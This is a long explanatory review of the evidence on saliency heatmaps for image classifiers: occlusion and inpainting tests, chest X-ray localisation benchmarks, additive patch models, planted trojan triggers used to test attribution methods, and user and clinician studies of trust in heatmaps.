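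For about 80% of images, VGG needed at most ten patches, or a fifth of the picture. For VGG, the search found an average of 1.87 sufficient regions per image when regions could not overlap, and 4.51 when any two could share one patch. For ResNet, the averages were 1.73 and 3.41. However, another table in the paper reports only one non-overlapping region for VGG in 79% of images and two in 15%, which implies an average of about 1.2. The usual summary of "about two" may therefore be too high.

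If covering the bright region has little effect, the user can leave it covered, compute a new map and cover the next bright region. A large drop at the second step suggests that the two regions provide overlapping evidence. Testing every pair in a grid of 49 patches would take 1,176 runs for each filling.

The 90% rule doesn't work well for borderline images. If a two-class model gives the original label a probability of 0.525, a region passes with 90% of that, or 0.4725, even though the rival class then wins. For close calls, a better rule requires the region alone to make the original label score higher than the rival. A separate search with the classes swapped can find regions that are enough on their own for the rival to win.

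Byra and Skibbe (2025), in *Generating visual explanations from deep networks using implicit neural representations*, find such regions one after another. They train a small network to draw a mask, and they blur the image outside it. They penalize each new mask for overlapping earlier ones. On 752 ImageNet photographs, an average of 68% of the first mask was on the object, compared with 42% of the second and 30% of the third. In a photograph of a boat, later masks covered water and sky. For some images, different random starting points produced first masks that didn't overlap, so a method that shows only one region may be choosing somewhat arbitrarily among several.

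Shitole and colleagues display several sufficient regions in a structured attention graph. The graph starts with up to three regions and shows the class's probability as their patches are removed one at a time. In one example, VGG mistook a seashore for a shopping cart. It gave "shopping cart" a probability of 52% from a fence alone and more than 83% from the fence together with its reflection.

In one study, 60 students saw two partly covered versions of an image and had to choose the one with the higher score for the original class. Those given the graphs averaged 8.6 correct answers out of 10, compared with 5.3 for Grad-CAM and 5.4 for another heatmap method. Guessing would average 5. The graph has an advantage in this task because it already contains the results of similar deletions.

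### Replacing objects with generated content

Image generators can fill a region with realistic content. In *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025), Aghakishiyeva, Zhou and colleagues edited 44 drone photographs in which a model had found seals. The model is an object detector, which draws boxes around objects and gives each box a confidence score, so these results don't involve a margin between two classes.

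| Edit | Images in which the model no longer found seals |
|---|---|
| Replace the seals with ice or water | 36 of 44 (81.8%) |
| Replace the seals with boats | 26 of 44 (59.1%) |
| Keep the seals but change the background | 42 of 660 (6.4%) |

The removals and the background changes together suggest that the detector depends much more on the seals than on their surroundings. In the eight images where it still found a seal after removal, the reported average confidence was only 0.108, although the original detections had to reach 0.40. The 0.108 is consistent with an average over all 44 images, with the other 36 counted as zero. If so, the average confidence in the eight images was about 0.59, not far below the original average of 0.696.

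The boat test is harder to interpret because the generator produced a convincing boat in only 20 of the 44 images. The detector still found a seal in ten of those 20. In the other 24, the generator removed the seal without adding a boat, so a lost detection there doesn't show how the detector responds to boats. Aghakishiyeva and colleagues also found that two similar-looking replacements could give opposite results. The user should therefore inspect every edit and generate several versions.

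Cohen and colleagues apply the idea to the runner-up class. Their method selects the 10% to 50% of the image that is brightest in the heatmap and uses Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to repaint it as the runner-up. The edit counts only if the classifier then predicts that class, which excludes accidental flips to unrelated classes. The score is lower if the new evidence for the runner-up lies outside both the repainted area and the areas that already supported that class.

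To check whether the test could distinguish useful maps from random ones, the researchers scored both and measured the average gap between the scores on a common scale. For ResNet, the gap was 0.49 with repainting and between 0.22 and 0.43 with deletion, blur or average colour. For VGG, it was 0.55 with repainting and between 0.10 and 0.42 with the other methods. On a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, repainting had no clear advantage over blur or average colour.

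Repainting a region to look like the rival class both removes evidence for the predicted class and adds evidence for the rival. In the dog example, removing the ear lowers the margin by 0.8. If a new ear adds 0.5 to the rival's logit, the margin drops by 1.3 in total, only 0.8 of which measures the original ear's importance. Filling the region with neutral content instead can separate the two effects. Near the decision boundary, painting the rival almost anywhere might also flip the label, so the controls should repaint random regions with the same instruction.

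The generator could reliably draw only 661 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes well enough for the test with ResNet and VGG. Cohen and colleagues repaint at most half the image because the generator often just adds another object when it has more space.

Some editing tools also change pixels outside the requested region. In the 368 edited photographs that Kuturin and colleagues collected, the median share of the changed area that lay outside the requested region was 34.5% for one tool, 1.14% for another and 0.19% for a third. Restoring the original pixels outside the region would undo these changes but could leave a visible edge. If the classifier detects AI-generated images, a realistic filling may itself add evidence of AI generation.

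### When a counterfactual image is more useful

A counterfactual image shows what the input might look like if the classifier gave another answer. It is more useful than a heatmap when the user needs to know which property of a region matters. The earlier contrast map for "spoonbill rather than flamingo" highlights the neck, but the model could be responding to the neck's shape, length or colour. Images that change one of these properties at a time can test each explanation.

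A counterfactual can also show evidence that the original image lacks, such as the stroke that would turn the earlier ambiguous digit into a clear 9. A heatmap may colour the gap where the stroke is missing, but the user still has to work out what should be there.

A heatmap is more practical when the user doesn't yet know where to look, since it covers the whole image at once. The user can then create counterfactuals for the most promising regions, one towards each class if the input is borderline.

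These images need controls too. If the user repaints the dog's ear without changing its appearance, the margin should barely change, and any change comes from the repainting itself. Suppose several such repaintings lower the margin by 0.15 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.2. If giving the ear the rival breed's shape then lowers the margin from 0.1 to −0.05, the label flips, but the drop is no larger than the average from repainting alone. If the new shape lowers the margin by 0.8 in most versions, the ear's shape probably affects the choice between the breeds.

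## Inferring an object or the model's reasoning from a bright region

A controlled test can show that a prediction depends on a bright region, but people usually want to conclude more. Suppose a chest X-ray model makes a borderline call for pneumothorax, and the heatmap is bright at the top of the left lung. A doctor might say the model "saw the collapsed lung". That remark combines four claims, and each needs different evidence.

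| Claim | In the example | Evidence needed beyond the heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence | The margin depends on the bright region | Covering the region changes the margin more than covering matched controls |
| Content | The collapsed lung is in the bright region | A radiologist's outline or another kind of scan |
| Recognition | The model represents the region as a collapsed lung | The model responds to collapsed lungs that look different from this one, and not to other things that look similar |
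| Reasoning | The model made the call because of the air around the lung, as a radiologist would | The call remains when things that often accompany a collapsed lung are absent, and disappears when only those things are present |

Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube to drain the air, and the tube may cross the same part of the image as the collapsed lung. Even if the model had responded only to the tube, covering that region would lower the margin, showing that the output depends on it, and a radiologist would confirm that the collapsed lung is there.

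It is hard to tell by eye whether a network has recognised an object, because many different features occupy the same pixels. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, pasted small pieces of natural images into photographs to find which ones changed the label a network assigned. The results suggested that the network treated black and white birds like killer whales, parallel lines like spatulas, and red or orange cars like fiddler crabs. If a heatmap highlights the whale in a photograph of a killer whale, the network may have recognised the animal or responded to a black and white pattern.

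### How well heatmaps match radiologists' outlines

The largest body of evidence on the content of bright regions comes from CheXlocalize, a set of chest X-rays on which radiologists outlined the findings. Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022) used it to compare heatmaps with human experts in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*. They trained three kinds of convolutional network on CheXpert, averaged the predictions and maps over several saved versions of each, and tested seven saliency methods: Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Eigen-CAM, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, layer-wise relevance propagation and occlusion.

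The test set had 668 X-rays from 500 patients and covered ten findings, including an enlarged heart and support devices such as pacemakers and tubes. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines. To provide a human benchmark, three others separately outlined the same findings and marked the most representative point of each. Software converted each heatmap into an outline by applying a brightness cut-off.

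Saporta and colleagues measured the overlap of two outlines as the area they share divided by the total area they cover. They also calculated a hit rate, the share of maps whose brightest pixel lies inside the reference outline. The main comparison used only X-rays that had both a reference outline and a marked area on the map, so that the classifier's mistakes would not lower the heatmap methods' scores.

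Grad-CAM generally did best, but its overlap was on average 24.0% worse than the radiologists' and its hit rate 29.4% worse. These differences are relative, so 24% worse than an overlap of 0.50 would be 0.38. For lung lesions, the overlap was 76.2% worse and the hit rate 65.9% worse. Grad-CAM had significantly better overlap than the radiologists for atelectasis (partly collapsed lung tissue) and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material). Even the radiologists' outlines had a best average overlap with the reference of only 0.720, for an enlarged heart.

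Accurate classification did not guarantee an accurate map. The model scored an X-ray with a support device higher than one without a device 96.9% of the time, but Grad-CAM's brightest pixel was on the device in only 35.5% of cases.

Overlap was better for large findings and worse for elongated or irregular ones. Low resolution may be part of the reason. Saporta and colleagues note that software enlarges Grad-CAM's 14 by 14 grid to an image about 2,000 pixels wide, so each cell is roughly 143 pixels wide and a small lesion can fit inside one. A radiologist who looked at the maps also found that they often merged separate areas of disease into one large patch.

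### What low confidence says about a map

Saporta and colleagues found that Grad-CAM's overlap tended to be higher when the model gave a finding a higher probability. Spearman's rank correlation across all ten findings was 0.285, based on 2,365 cases. The relationship is weak to moderate, and the way they calculated it probably made it stronger.

The analysis included false positives and false negatives, which have zero overlap by definition. Suppose that every correct positive call has an overlap of 0.4. If 90% of the confident cases are correct and 50% of the low-confidence ones are, the average overlaps are 0.36 and 0.20. Confidence then predicts overlap even though the maps of correct calls are equally good at both confidence levels. The software also blanked any map whose probability was below a cut-off, so a missed finding below that cut-off automatically got an overlap of zero.

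A second analysis avoids some of this by counting hits, and only on X-rays that have the finding. Higher confidence was associated with more hits for four of the ten findings. Saporta and colleagues call these X-rays true positives, but their definition requires only a reference outline and a brightest pixel, which every map has. The group can therefore include X-rays where the model missed the finding.

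The results give some reason to expect the bright area on a low-confidence chest X-ray to locate the disease poorly. They give less reason to think the map is unfaithful, since the model may have relied on something outside the diseased area. The results also concern probability, which differs from closeness to the threshold. For the earlier model with a pneumothorax threshold of 0.053, probabilities of 0.06 and 0.001 are both low, but only 0.06 is close to the threshold.

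Poor overlap has several possible causes. The model may use the wrong part of the image and the map may show this correctly, the model may use the finding while the map highlights another area, or both the model and the map may be wrong. Saporta and colleagues conclude that overlap alone can hardly distinguish these cases.

Good overlap between a map and people's markings is also ambiguous. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026) points out that localisation measures this overlap, not how much the classifier depends on the marked region. Its case study uses brain scans in which earlier researchers could predict the tumour type from parts of the image outside the tumour. A classifier trained on these scans might use both the tumour and the rest of the image, and a map concentrated on the tumour would not show which mattered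 more.

Kuturin and colleagues found both kinds of mismatch in their study of AI-edited photographs. A simple edge detector, which doesn't use the classifier, put its brightest pixel in the marked region 65.0% of the time. It did better than every heatmap method that produced a map for all 200 photographs. One method that passed the study's faithfulness checks was worse at locating the marked pixels than a random map.

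### A model that adds up separate patches

One way to rule out errors in attribution is to build a model whose output is a simple sum over regions. Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues (2026), in *MedicalPatchNet*, divide a chest X-ray of 512 by 512 pixels into 64 square patches. The same network processes each patch separately and gives it a logit $z_i$ for each finding. The logit for the whole image is the average:

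$$Z=\frac{1}{64}\sum_{i=1}^{64}z_i$$

A patch with a logit of 6.4 therefore contributes exactly 0.1 to the image's logit. If the image's margin is 0.1, replacing that patch with one whose logit is 0 moves the image onto the boundary. The patch logits are the heatmap, so this analysis requires no separate attribution method.

This restriction reduced accuracy only slightly. The model gave a positive X-ray a higher score than a negative one 90.7% of the time on average over the ten findings, compared with 90.8% for an ordinary network of the same type. The table gives the hit rates on CheXlocalize. The scaled maps are the patch logits multiplied by the predicted probability.

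| Finding | Patch map | Scaled patch map | Grad-CAM on the ordinary network | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung opacity | 0.395 | 0.493 | 0.424 | 0.559 |
| Atelectasis | 0.389 | 0.490 | 0.406 | 0.870 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.269 | 0.464 | 0.376 | 0.972 |
| Consolidation | 0.482 | 0.540 | 0.516 | 0.510 |
| Edema | 0.601 | 0.648 | 0.650 | 0.769 |
| Widened central chest | 0.320 | 0.419 | 0.392 | 0.957 |
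| Lung lesion | 0.564 | 0.281 | 0.216 | 0.850 |
| Pleural effusion | 0.372 | 0.466 | 0.308 | 0.718 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.794 | 0.498 | 0.195 | 1.000 |
| Support devices | 0.668 | 0.409 | 0.272 | 0.933 |
| Average | 0.485 | 0.471 | 0.376 | 0.814 |

The unscaled patch maps have the best average of the automatic methods, but they beat Grad-CAM on only four findings. Their lead comes mainly from pneumothorax, support devices and lung lesions, and the pneumothorax result is very uncertain (95% interval 0.500 to 1.000). The scaled maps have a smaller but more consistent advantage.

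The ranking also depends on the measure. For correctly detected findings, Grad-CAM had an average overlap of 0.227, and the patch maps had about 0.17. When Wienholt and colleagues included false positives and false negatives, the scaled patch maps scored higher than Grad-CAM (0.069 vs. 0.052).

A hit rate below 0.5 from an additive model is informative because faulty attribution can't explain the misses. Some may come from the size of the patches, but others probably occur because the model uses different areas from the ones radiologists outline. Radiologists outline the whole of an enlarged heart, for example, while a model may need only its edges. The comparison doesn't show that Grad-CAM misrepresented the ordinary network, since the two kinds of map explain different models.

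Wienholt and colleagues use a thought experiment to explain why localisation can reward the wrong method. In a set of X-rays, every image with a fracture has an "R" marker and every image without one has an "L", and the model uses only the markers. A method that correctly highlights the marker gets a lower localisation score than one that highlights random bones, because the random method sometimes hits a fracture by chance.

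In a real example, the model wrongly diagnosed a pneumothorax, and the patch map followed the course of a chest tube. Grad-CAM and two related methods also highlighted the tube when applied to the ordinary network. The map is useful here because it highlights a different location from the one a radiologist would use to make the diagnosis.

An additive model can't combine evidence from distant patches the way a doctor might combine an enlarged heart with changes in both lungs. An image-wide difference, such as the contrast settings of one manufacturer's scanner, affects all the patches about equally, so the map looks fairly uniform and doesn't identify the cause.

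### Tests in which researchers planted the cause

Casper and colleagues avoided the problem of unknown causes by planting the causes themselves. Their benchmark contains 12 trojans, which are hidden associations between a trigger and a wrong label. The triggers are patches, textures such as wood grain that cover the whole image, or ordinary objects such as forks.

They tested heatmaps only on the patch triggers, such as a smiley face that makes the network classify an image as "bullfrog". They planted each trigger by adding the patch to one in every 3,000 training images and changing those images' labels to the chosen one. After training, the four patches produced the chosen label 92.0% to 98.0% of the time.

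Casper and colleagues then used 16 methods to make maps for 100 images containing triggers, using two networks. They measured how well each map correlated with the patch's true location. Only occlusion consistently did better than an edge detector. The plain gradient, LIME and a few others did slightly better than the edge detector on average, but most methods tended to do worse.

The test gave the methods an advantage, because an engineer looking for an unknown fault would not normally have images that already contain the trigger. But the measure requires a map to cover the whole patch. If the smiley's mouth alone were enough to trigger the label, a faithful map might highlight only the mouth and score poorly. As with the triggers in the benchmark by Yang and colleagues, most of these predictions were probably far from the boundary. Occlusion's lead may not carry over to a borderline image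 with several weak causes, since Casper and colleagues note that occlusion struggles with sets of features that act together.

Viviano, Simpson and colleagues asked in *Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (2019) whether a map that highlights the wrong place explains why a model fails on new data. In one experiment, networks had to detect pneumonia on X-rays taken from two directions. In the training set, 90% of the patients with pneumonia were X-rayed from one direction, and in the test set the relationship was reversed. A network that learned to recognise the direction would therefore give healthy test patients higher pneumonia scores than sick ones.

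The researchers tried several ways of discouraging networks from using anything outside boxes that experts had drawn around the disease:

- Masking scrambles the pixels outside the box during training.
- ActDiff penalises differences between the network's internal responses to the full image and to the masked one.
- The adversarial method trains the network so that a second network can't tell from those responses whether the image was masked.
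- GradMask and RRR penalise large gradients outside the box.

The table shows the AUC and how much the Integrated Gradients map overlaps the box. The AUC is the probability that a random sick patient gets a higher score than a random healthy one.

| Training | AUC on reversed data | Overlap with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Masking | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| ActDiff | 0.68 | 0.02 |
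| Adversarial | 0.62 | 0.05 |
| GradMask | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| RRR | 0.21 | 0.05 |

ActDiff produced the most accurate networks, but their maps had the lowest overlap. GradMask tied for the highest overlap, but its networks did no better than chance. Someone choosing a network by how sensible its maps looked would therefore have rejected the most accurate ones.

The relationship was closer in other experiments. When the networks had to detect an enlarged heart on X-rays from two hospitals, ActDiff and GradMask slightly improved the AUC and greatly improved the overlap. On artificial images with a misleading box in a corner, training runs that produced better maps also tended to produce better predictions. A map can show a cue in one place, but a change of view alters the whole image. Viviano and colleagues therefore suggest that poor generalisation may not always have a localised cause.

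The datasets were small and the shifts extreme, so the result may not hold in milder cases. It is also unclear whether the maps were unfaithful, because a network trained with ActDiff may have used areas outside the box that happened to be reliable. Still, the experiment shows that a bright patch in the expected place is weak evidence for a claim about the model's reasoning.

### Similar maps for a husky and a flute

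*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) shows two saliency maps of the same photograph of a Siberian husky, one of the evidence for "Siberian husky" and one of the evidence for "transverse flute". The maps look essentially the same, so the explanation for the correct label also serves as the explanation for an absurd one. Rudin argues that a user who knows which part of an image a network uses still doesn't know what the network does with it.

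Rudin also criticises the common practice of publishing maps only for the correct class. A reader who saw only the husky map would probably take it as a sign that the network had recognised the dog. The flute map removes that impression, and producing it takes only one more run of the software.

Normalisation could explain part of the resemblance. If so, a common colour scale would make the flute map almost blank. A common scale helps less near a decision boundary, where the rival class is often another dog breed with an almost equal logit. The two class maps can then look alike on any scale, as the maps of leading classes often did in the tests by Williamson and colleagues. A contrast map shows which parts of the image favour one breed over the other, but it doesn't identify the feature in those parts that made the difference.

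### Cases in which a map exposed a wrong cue

Heatmaps have helped researchers find serious faults. In the best-known case, a classifier relied on a watermark to recognise horses. The watermark appeared in the lower left corner of about a fifth of the horse pictures in PASCAL VOC, a collection of photographs used in an object-recognition competition. *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification*, a 2020 paper that repeated the experiment on another kind of model, recounts that the original classifier failed when researchers removed the watermark.

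*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) named such classifiers after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its master's reactions. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reports that the competition's winning method also recognised boats by the water and trains by the rails. The organisers and participants had overlooked the watermarks for years.

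In the repeated experiment, the model learned to treat horses as anomalies among ordinary ImageNet photographs. Its heatmaps again highlighted watermarks, and it also gave high scores to bars, grids and fences. Reliance on fences is less obvious than reliance on watermarks, since people might accept a fence as part of a normal picture of a horse.

The watermark was easy to notice because it was a recognisable object where no part of the horse should be. Removing it changed the horse classifier's answers, which confirmed the fault. Brightness alone would not have confirmed it, because in Clark and colleagues' experiment with cats and dogs, a watermark was bright on the maps even when the networks had learned not to rely on it.

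The map of a borderline image may not reveal that a classifier relies on a shortcut. Suppose a classifier compares "horse" with "cow", and the horse's body adds 0.1 to the margin while a watermark in the corner adds 3. An image with the watermark has a margin of 3.1, and its contrast map is brightest at the watermark. An image without it has a margin of 0.1, and its map highlights only the horse. This borderline map looks as a person would expect, although the classifier has learned very little about horses. An engineer who suspects a shortcut therefore needs to compare maps of borderline images with maps of confident ones from the same class.

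### A tutorial's reading of low confidence

People also use heatmaps to explain why a correct prediction has low confidence. A tutorial for OpenVINO, a software toolkit for running neural networks, shows four photographs that a 1,000-class network labelled correctly with low confidence. Three show Shih-Tzus, with probabilities of 0.18, 0.18 and 0.20, and one shows a golden retriever, with 0.18. The tutorial concludes that the dogs' key features are hidden or altered, so the model uses the whole animal and relies mostly on high-level features.

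The maps don't establish any of this. A broad bright area can result from a decision based on the whole dog, but it can also come from a coarse grid or from weak values stretched to the full colour range. Whether a feature is high-level depends on the network's internal layers, which a map of the image doesn't show. The tutorial doesn't mask any part of the dogs to see whether the probabilities change.

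These predictions may not be borderline either. The program lists every class with a probability above 0.15, and it lists only one for each photograph. The margin could be anywhere from about 0.2, if the runner-up had a probability just below 0.15, to about 5.4, if the remaining 0.82 were spread evenly over the other 999 classes.

The low confidence may come partly from the tutorial's code. Software normally prepares an image by subtracting the training set's average pixel value and dividing by the standard deviation. The tutorial swaps these two values, so the network receives images with roughly half the usual contrast. The network still assigns a beagle image a probability of 0.97, so the mistake doesn't make every prediction uncertain, but it could affect some pictures more than others.

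The first step would be to correct the code and run the photographs again. If the probabilities stayed low, the user could list the leading classes, make a contrast map for the top two, and cover the face and body in turn, with controls. To test whether hidden features caused the low probabilities, the user could compare photographs of the same dog with its face visible and partly covered.

The tutorial's last group includes a clearer close call, a photograph that gets 0.43 for "Samoyed" and 0.39 for "crib", a logit margin of about 0.1. The two class maps highlight different areas, and both objects are plainly visible, so the margin is probably small because the photograph contains two objects and the probabilities are split between their labels. In another photograph, of a golden retriever, the network gives "Labrador retriever" 0.57 and the correct breed 0.30. The tutorial says that the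 network focuses on the whole face here, which doesn't explain why the wrong breed scored higher.

### Methods that try to name what the model detected

Concept-based methods try to connect a prediction with something that people can name, such as stripes or a curved neck. One approach uses concept activation vectors. The user collects pictures that show the concept and others that don't, and records the network's internal responses $h$ to each at a chosen layer. A simple linear classifier then learns to separate the two groups, and the direction that separates them, $v$, represents the concept. The effect of the concept on a close call is the derivative of the margin in that direction:

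$$D=\nabla_h m\cdot v$$

The earlier contrast map for "spoonbill rather than flamingo" highlighted the bird's neck but didn't show whether its shape or colour mattered. Suppose $D$ is −0.8 for "S-shaped neck" and −0.05 for "pink". Strengthening the representation of an S-shaped neck would then lower the spoonbill's margin much faster than strengthening that of pink. These values would be evidence for recognition, which the heatmap can't provide by itself.

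The result depends heavily on the example pictures. If most of the S-shaped necks belong to pink birds standing in water, the direction $v$ may represent a mixture of neck, colour and water. Even a random direction will usually have some effect on the margin, so the user needs to repeat the calculation with unrelated sets of pictures. $D$ is a derivative, so it describes only small changes. The method can't reveal a concept that nobody thought to test.

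Prototype networks learn typical image patches for each class and classify a new image by how closely its regions resemble them. The explanation pairs a region with a patch from the training set, but a person still has to guess whether the two are alike in shape, colour or texture. Wienholt and colleagues trained two such networks on CheXpert. One performed close to chance, and the other made meaningful predictions for only a few of the 14 labels. They used the public code with its default settings, so more tuning might have produced better results.

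Feature synthesis does not need a list of concepts. It generates images or patches that push the network towards a chosen class, and people then try to work out what these have in common. Casper and colleagues point out that even a recognisable result may affect the network through a hidden pattern instead of the feature people notice, so they also search about 265,000 natural images for pieces that produce similar internal responses.

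In their largest test, they paired each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes with the five classes that the network most often confused with it. These pairs probably include many of the rival classes in borderline cases. Of the 50,000 natural patches they selected, 6.9% changed the label to the intended class in at least half of the images where they were pasted, compared with 10.4% of patches cut from pictures of the intended class. A successful patch suggests a feature that could favour the rival, but the user still has to check whether the borderline image contains that feature and whether altering it changes the margin.

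## How people read heatmaps on uncertain and wrong predictions

Many people who see a heatmap can't alter the image and rerun the classifier. They look at the image, the label and the map, and decide whether to accept the label. Experiments with the public and with clinicians suggest that heatmaps sometimes help people accept correct labels but do little to help them notice wrong ones.

### Accepting or rejecting a label

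Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 members of the public to decide whether an image classifier's labels were right. About half judged ImageNet photographs, and the rest judged photographs of 120 dog breeds. Each person answered 30 test questions. Before each question, they saw a definition of the label and three random training images from that class. Everyone then saw the image, the label and the network's confidence, which is the probability of its top class.

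The participants worked with one of five displays. One group saw nothing more. The others also saw one of the following:

- a Grad-CAM map
- an Extremal Perturbation map, which shows the small areas that maximise the class's score
- a map from an object detector that highlights the most conspicuous object and doesn't use the classifier
- the three training images of the predicted class that were most similar to the input, according to the network's internal features

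Nguyen and colleagues sorted unaltered photographs into three sets by the network's confidence. Each set had 50 correct labels and 50 wrong ones.

| Set | Confidence in correct labels | Confidence in wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.8 to 1 | below 0.3 |
| Medium | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Hard | below 0.3 | 0.8 to 1 |

The Hard set therefore consists of images on which the model's confidence is misleading. The Medium set is not a set of borderline inputs either, because in a 1,000-class model a top probability between 0.4 and 0.6 is compatible with any margin from 0 to about 7.3.

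The next table gives the percentage of correct answers. Accepting every label would score 50%.

| Display | ImageNet Easy | ImageNet Medium | ImageNet Hard | Dogs Easy | Dogs Medium | Dogs Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 85.4 | 73.6 | 59.6 | 77.0 | 52.4 | 45.3 |
| Grad-CAM | 87.5 | 75.2 | 58.7 | 76.7 | 58.1 | 39.9 |
| Extremal Perturbation | 91.8 | 71.0 | 57.6 | 72.6 | 51.7 | 43.5 |
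| Object detector | 89.3 | 72.1 | 55.5 | 77.1 | 56.2 | 43.7 |
| Nearest examples | 92.7 | 71.1 | 65.0 | 78.4 | 50.0 | 39.6 |

Each figure comes from only about 200 answers, so a gap of less than about 9 points in the Medium and Hard columns could easily be chance. This includes Grad-CAM's lead on both Medium sets and the nearest examples' lead on hard ImageNet images. The evidence for nearest examples is stronger across all the ImageNet images, including some the researchers had altered to fool the network. On this full set, people with nearest examples were right 76.1% of the time, significantly more often than people with Grad-CAM (72.6%) or the object detector (72.1%).

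The Easy and Hard sets each mix high-confidence and low-confidence predictions, but Nguyen and colleagues also report results separately for correct and wrong labels, so the ImageNet images with a confidence below 0.3 can be regrouped across the two sets. With correct and wrong labels weighted equally, people judged 86% of these images' labels correctly with nearest examples, 83% with Extremal Perturbation, 78% with Grad-CAM and 77% with the confidence alone. When the confidence was at least 0.8, they judged between 67% and 71% correctly with each of the five displays. The examples therefore seem to have helped most when the network's confidence was low, although the experiment wasn't designed for this comparison.

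Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the examples helped on hard images by giving people a reason to accept the correct label. These images often show partly hidden or unusual objects, or several objects at once. In one, African hunting dogs were partly hidden, and the examples showed the same species close up. The heatmaps often just highlighted the main object. The explanation is based on individual images and was not tested, but the results are consistent with it. Compared with confidence alone, the examples raised the acceptance of correct labels in the Hard set from 76% to 84%, but the rejection of wrong labels only from 43% to 45%.

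Nearest examples worked less well in the Medium set. About 63% of the Medium images that people misjudged when shown nearest examples had debatable official labels. An image that fits two classes may have no single correct label, so scoring people on whether they accept or reject one label can be a poor measure of how well they understood the image.

Heatmaps did improve estimated overall accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues estimated what accuracy would be if the three sets appeared as often as they do in ImageNet. An automatic rule that accepts any label with a confidence of at least 0.55 would be right 80.8% of the time. People shown the confidence score would be right 84.8% of the time, and people also shown the best heatmap would be right 88.8% of the time. Most of the benefit of heatmaps comes from confident, correct predictions, because easy images dominate the estimate. People wrongly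 rejected about 8% of these predictions without a heatmap, compared with 2% with Grad-CAM.

With the dog breeds, the automatic rule did better than people using confidence scores or heatmaps. When the test included the altered images, people were right 57.2% of the time with nearest examples, significantly less than the 61.7% with confidence scores alone. The examples often showed a breed that few non-experts could tell apart from the true one.

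### Trust in explanations of wrong predictions

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) hid the class labels so that people had to rely on the explanations. They ran 19 experiments with 50 online participants each. In the first task, people saw one prediction at a time with its explanation and decided whether the prediction looked correct.

| Explanation | Correct predictions that people believed | Wrong predictions that people believed |
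|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, birds | 72.4% | 67.2% |
| Grad-CAM, ImageNet | 70.8% | 55.2% |
| BagNet, birds | 75.6% | 57.6% |
| BagNet, ImageNet | 66.0% | 64.4% |

Like MedicalPatchNet, the BagNet classifier adds up evidence from small regions, so its heatmaps show exactly the evidence it adds up. People still believed most of its wrong predictions.

These figures show how little a convincing map should change anyone's mind about a close call. Suppose a calibrated two-class model gives its label a probability of 0.525. If a viewer finds the Grad-CAM map convincing, and such maps convince people as often as they did with the birds, the probability that the label is correct becomes

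$$\frac{0.525\times0.724}{0.525\times0.724+0.475\times0.672}\approx0.54$$

With the ImageNet figures it becomes 0.59. Kim and colleagues didn't select images by margin, so the rates for real borderline inputs could differ.

The experiment had no group without explanations, because people with neither a label nor an explanation would have had no basis for a judgment. It therefore shows that people believe wrong predictions that come with heatmaps, but not that the heatmaps caused the belief. Nguyen and colleagues had a comparison group and found a small effect. On unaltered ImageNet photographs, people accepted 62.3% of the labels when shown the confidence alone and 64.3% with Grad-CAM. For dogs, acceptance rose from 66.7% to 69.1% with Grad-CAM and to about 73% with Extremal Perturbation or nearest examples.

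People also valued the explanations more than their performance justified. Kim and colleagues asked participants how much more accurate a model without explanations would have to be for them to prefer it. The average answer ranged from 6.2% for low-risk uses to 10.9% for high-risk ones.

### Clinicians

*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) tested 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers on X-rays of arms and hands. Each participant judged three examinations from a set of 21, first from the images alone, then with a Grad-CAM map, and finally with the model's diagnosis and percentage confidence. The model was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations, so the researchers had many chances to observe the effect of wrong advice.

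| Examinations | Accuracy without AI | After the heatmap | After the diagnosis and confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model correct | 49.2% | 49.2% | 62.6% |
| Model wrong | 62.3% | 58.8% | 57.5% |
| Abnormal | 62.7% | 58.5% | 70.3% |
| Normal | 47.8% | 48.6% | 53.4% |

When the model was correct, the heatmap didn't help, and all the improvement came with the written diagnosis. On abnormal X-rays, accuracy fell significantly after participants saw the heatmap, although the paper's text and table give slightly different averages. Students reported changing their minds after seeing the heatmap more often than qualified radiographers did, 23.5% of the time compared with 14.3%. The heatmap always came before the diagnosis, so the order may have affected the results. Many participants also viewed the X-rays on phones. Rainey and colleagues didn't compare confident and uncertain diagnoses, but the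 model's confidence was sometimes high when it was wrong, reaching 99.3% in one case.

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) describes a larger experiment with right and wrong advice. In it, 457 clinicians diagnosed the causes of respiratory failure, and half of them saw image-based explanations (Belli, *Study: AI model explanations fail to combat bias*, 2023). Accuracy rose by 4.4% when clinicians saw a standard model's predictions with explanations. It fell by 11.3% when the predictions came from a deliberately biased model, and explanations didn't reduce the harm, according to pslhub's summary (2023). Some of these explanations clearly pointed to irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80 (University of Michigan, *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*).

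Heatmaps may add little even when the model's advice is good. The 2026 systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the model's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a SmoothGrad map. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant.

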